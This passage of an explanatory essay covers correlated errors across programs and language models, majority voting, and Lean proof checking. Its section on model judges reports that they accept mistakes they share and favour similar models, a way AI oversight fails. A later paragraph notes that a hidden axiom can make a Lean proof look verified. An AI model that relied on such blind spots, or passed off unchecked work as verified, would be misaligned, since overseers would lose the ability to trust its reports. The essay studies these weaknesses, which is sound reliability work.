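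The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the common faults came from misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent common faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

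Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. A vote among three would therefore have reduced failures at least 19-fold. The reduction could be larger, because two programs that fail on the same test don't always produce the same wrong output. If failures had been independent, at least two of the three would have failed together on only about one test in a million. An engineer who assumes independence would therefore expect such a system to be some 35 times as reliable as it is.

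Knight and Leveson similarly advised against relying on N-version programming in life-critical systems until there was more evidence, though they did not claim that it never works. They had tested only one small application, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of misrepresenting it.

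Cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs so cheap to produce. Versions written by one model may share more faults than programs written by 27 students, so it's important to know how similar different models' errors are.

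### When different models give the same wrong answer

One way to measure whether two models' errors are independent is to count how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this with multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
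| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, the fitted agreement rises from about 60% for two average models to about 74% for two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average. On HuggingFace, it rises only from 40% to 45%.

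Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong option, as the students did with cosines. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the rise. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be counted as making the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

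Counting only joint errors also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the average chance that two models give the same answer when each draws one according to its own probabilities. Let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the chance for two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The similarity of the models is then

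$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of questions with four options would agree 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42.

Two models can have a positive similarity without having learned the same misconceptions. Suppose both are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, their similarity is 0.15, because both do better on the easy questions. The cause makes no difference to someone who relies on a vote, but it matters for the remedy, because choosing a model with different training can't make a hard question easier.

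Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither of the two 2025 studies covers the leading models of 2026. As similarity rises, a second model catches a smaller share of the errors, but the total number of shared errors can still fall. If two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, comparing their answers misses the errors on 10% of questions. If two strong models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on four fifths of those, it misses the errors on only 4%.

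Shared errors also distort the verdicts of a model that judges others, because a judge will accept a mistake it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% against 41%. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

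Even a large group of models can all make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all of the 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 95% of questions even if each model had been right on only 70%.

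The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer but no vote can recover it. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The comparison with the best model is more useful, although someone has to know in advance which model is best.

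### A million steps without an error

When errors are nearly independent, voting can be very effective at removing them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

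A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model, chose each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt. No call included the rest of the history, so neither the mistakes in it nor its growing length could affect the model's reply.

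For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right reply with probability $p$, and all its wrong replies are the same (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, a wrong reply gets three votes ahead about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is:

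| Required lead | Error rate of 0.1% per reply | Error rate of 1% per reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | more than 99.9% | 98.9% |

The first row is the ordinary compounding-error formula. At an error rate of 0.1%, each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer, so a task with 1,000 times as many steps needs a lead one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, and the total computation grows in proportion to $s\ln s$.

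The cost stays low only if each call does very little. If one call made many moves, two replies would agree only if every move matched. According to the researchers' formula, with an error rate of 0.1% per move, making 1,000 moves per call would make the task about 2.7 times as expensive, and making 10,000 would make it about 22,000 times as expensive. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model doesn't become less accurate in longer replies.

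The system also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to extract an answer from them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves with errors in both of their first two votes. A confused reply seems more likely to repeat another reply's mistake, and voting can't correct mistakes that replies share.

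The system completed the puzzle without error when a reply needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. Errors in individual replies were not perfectly independent, since a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong reply had been more common than the right one on just one of the million moves, voting would probably have selected it and ruined the solution.

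This result was possible because people already know how to solve the puzzle, and the prompt supplied the strategy. The researchers could divide the task into tiny steps in advance, each needing only the position of the disks and the previous move. Every step had one right reply, so a program could count votes by exact match. The researchers could also measure the error rate on a sample of moves before choosing the required lead in votes. A short program solves the puzzle too, but Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test execution separately from insight.

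Few long tasks have all these features. Two good responses to the same request for a paragraph or a piece of code rarely match, and the next step in a research project may depend on everything that came before. The researchers have begun to let models divide up tasks themselves, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers. For now, their experiment shows that a model that sometimes makes mistakes can still complete a long task reliably, provided that someone can break the task into steps the model usually gets right.

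### What a proof checker guarantees

The most independent check available is often a program that was not trained on text. A sound checker never accepts a wrong solution to the problem as formally stated. The program that checked GPT-4's graph colourings was sound in this sense, and proof checkers do the same for mathematics.

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. A very short proof looks like this:

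`theorem bottles : 17 * 24 = 408 := rfl`

The last word makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. If the value in the statement were 418, Lean would reject the proof, however many language models had produced that answer.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least ten years. A version of its model Astra generated the arguments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", but Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contain no such gaps. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published attempts at ten other research problems without this kind of guarantee.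 OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Sound checking also lets a developer allow any number of attempts without accepting a wrong proof. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. That number matters for judging how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the accepted proofs are right. If a fallible checker accepts 1% of wrong proofs, a model that submits 1,000 wrong proofs will get about ten accepted, whereas a sound checker will accept none.

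The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match the intended one. Similarly, a model that enters 24 bottles per crate into a calculator instead of 42 will get a correct answer to the wrong question. In research mathematics, the mismatch can be much harder to see. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean can't go below zero, so 5 − 7 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no case satisfies them.

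A smaller risk is that an author can add an axiom that assumes what the proof should establish. A search for "sorry" wouldn't find it, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. The kernel could also contain a bug. Even a sound checker can reject a correct argument that nobody has written out in enough detail, so a failed check doesn't show that a claim is false. Most questions people ask a language model, such as whether a summary is fair, have no formal statement to check.

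Even so, a proof checker leaves people with much less to verify. The manuscript for OpenAI's ten results is 249 pages long, but formal statements and the definitions they depend on are normally far shorter than the proofs. An expert who trusts the checker's kernel can concentrate on whether the statements and definitions express the intended claims.

Redundancy can also help with this translation. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which two independent formal specifications were written for the same software and then compared mathematically. Mathematicians could likewise formalise a claim separately and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. This would expose a misreading by one of them, but not one that they all made.
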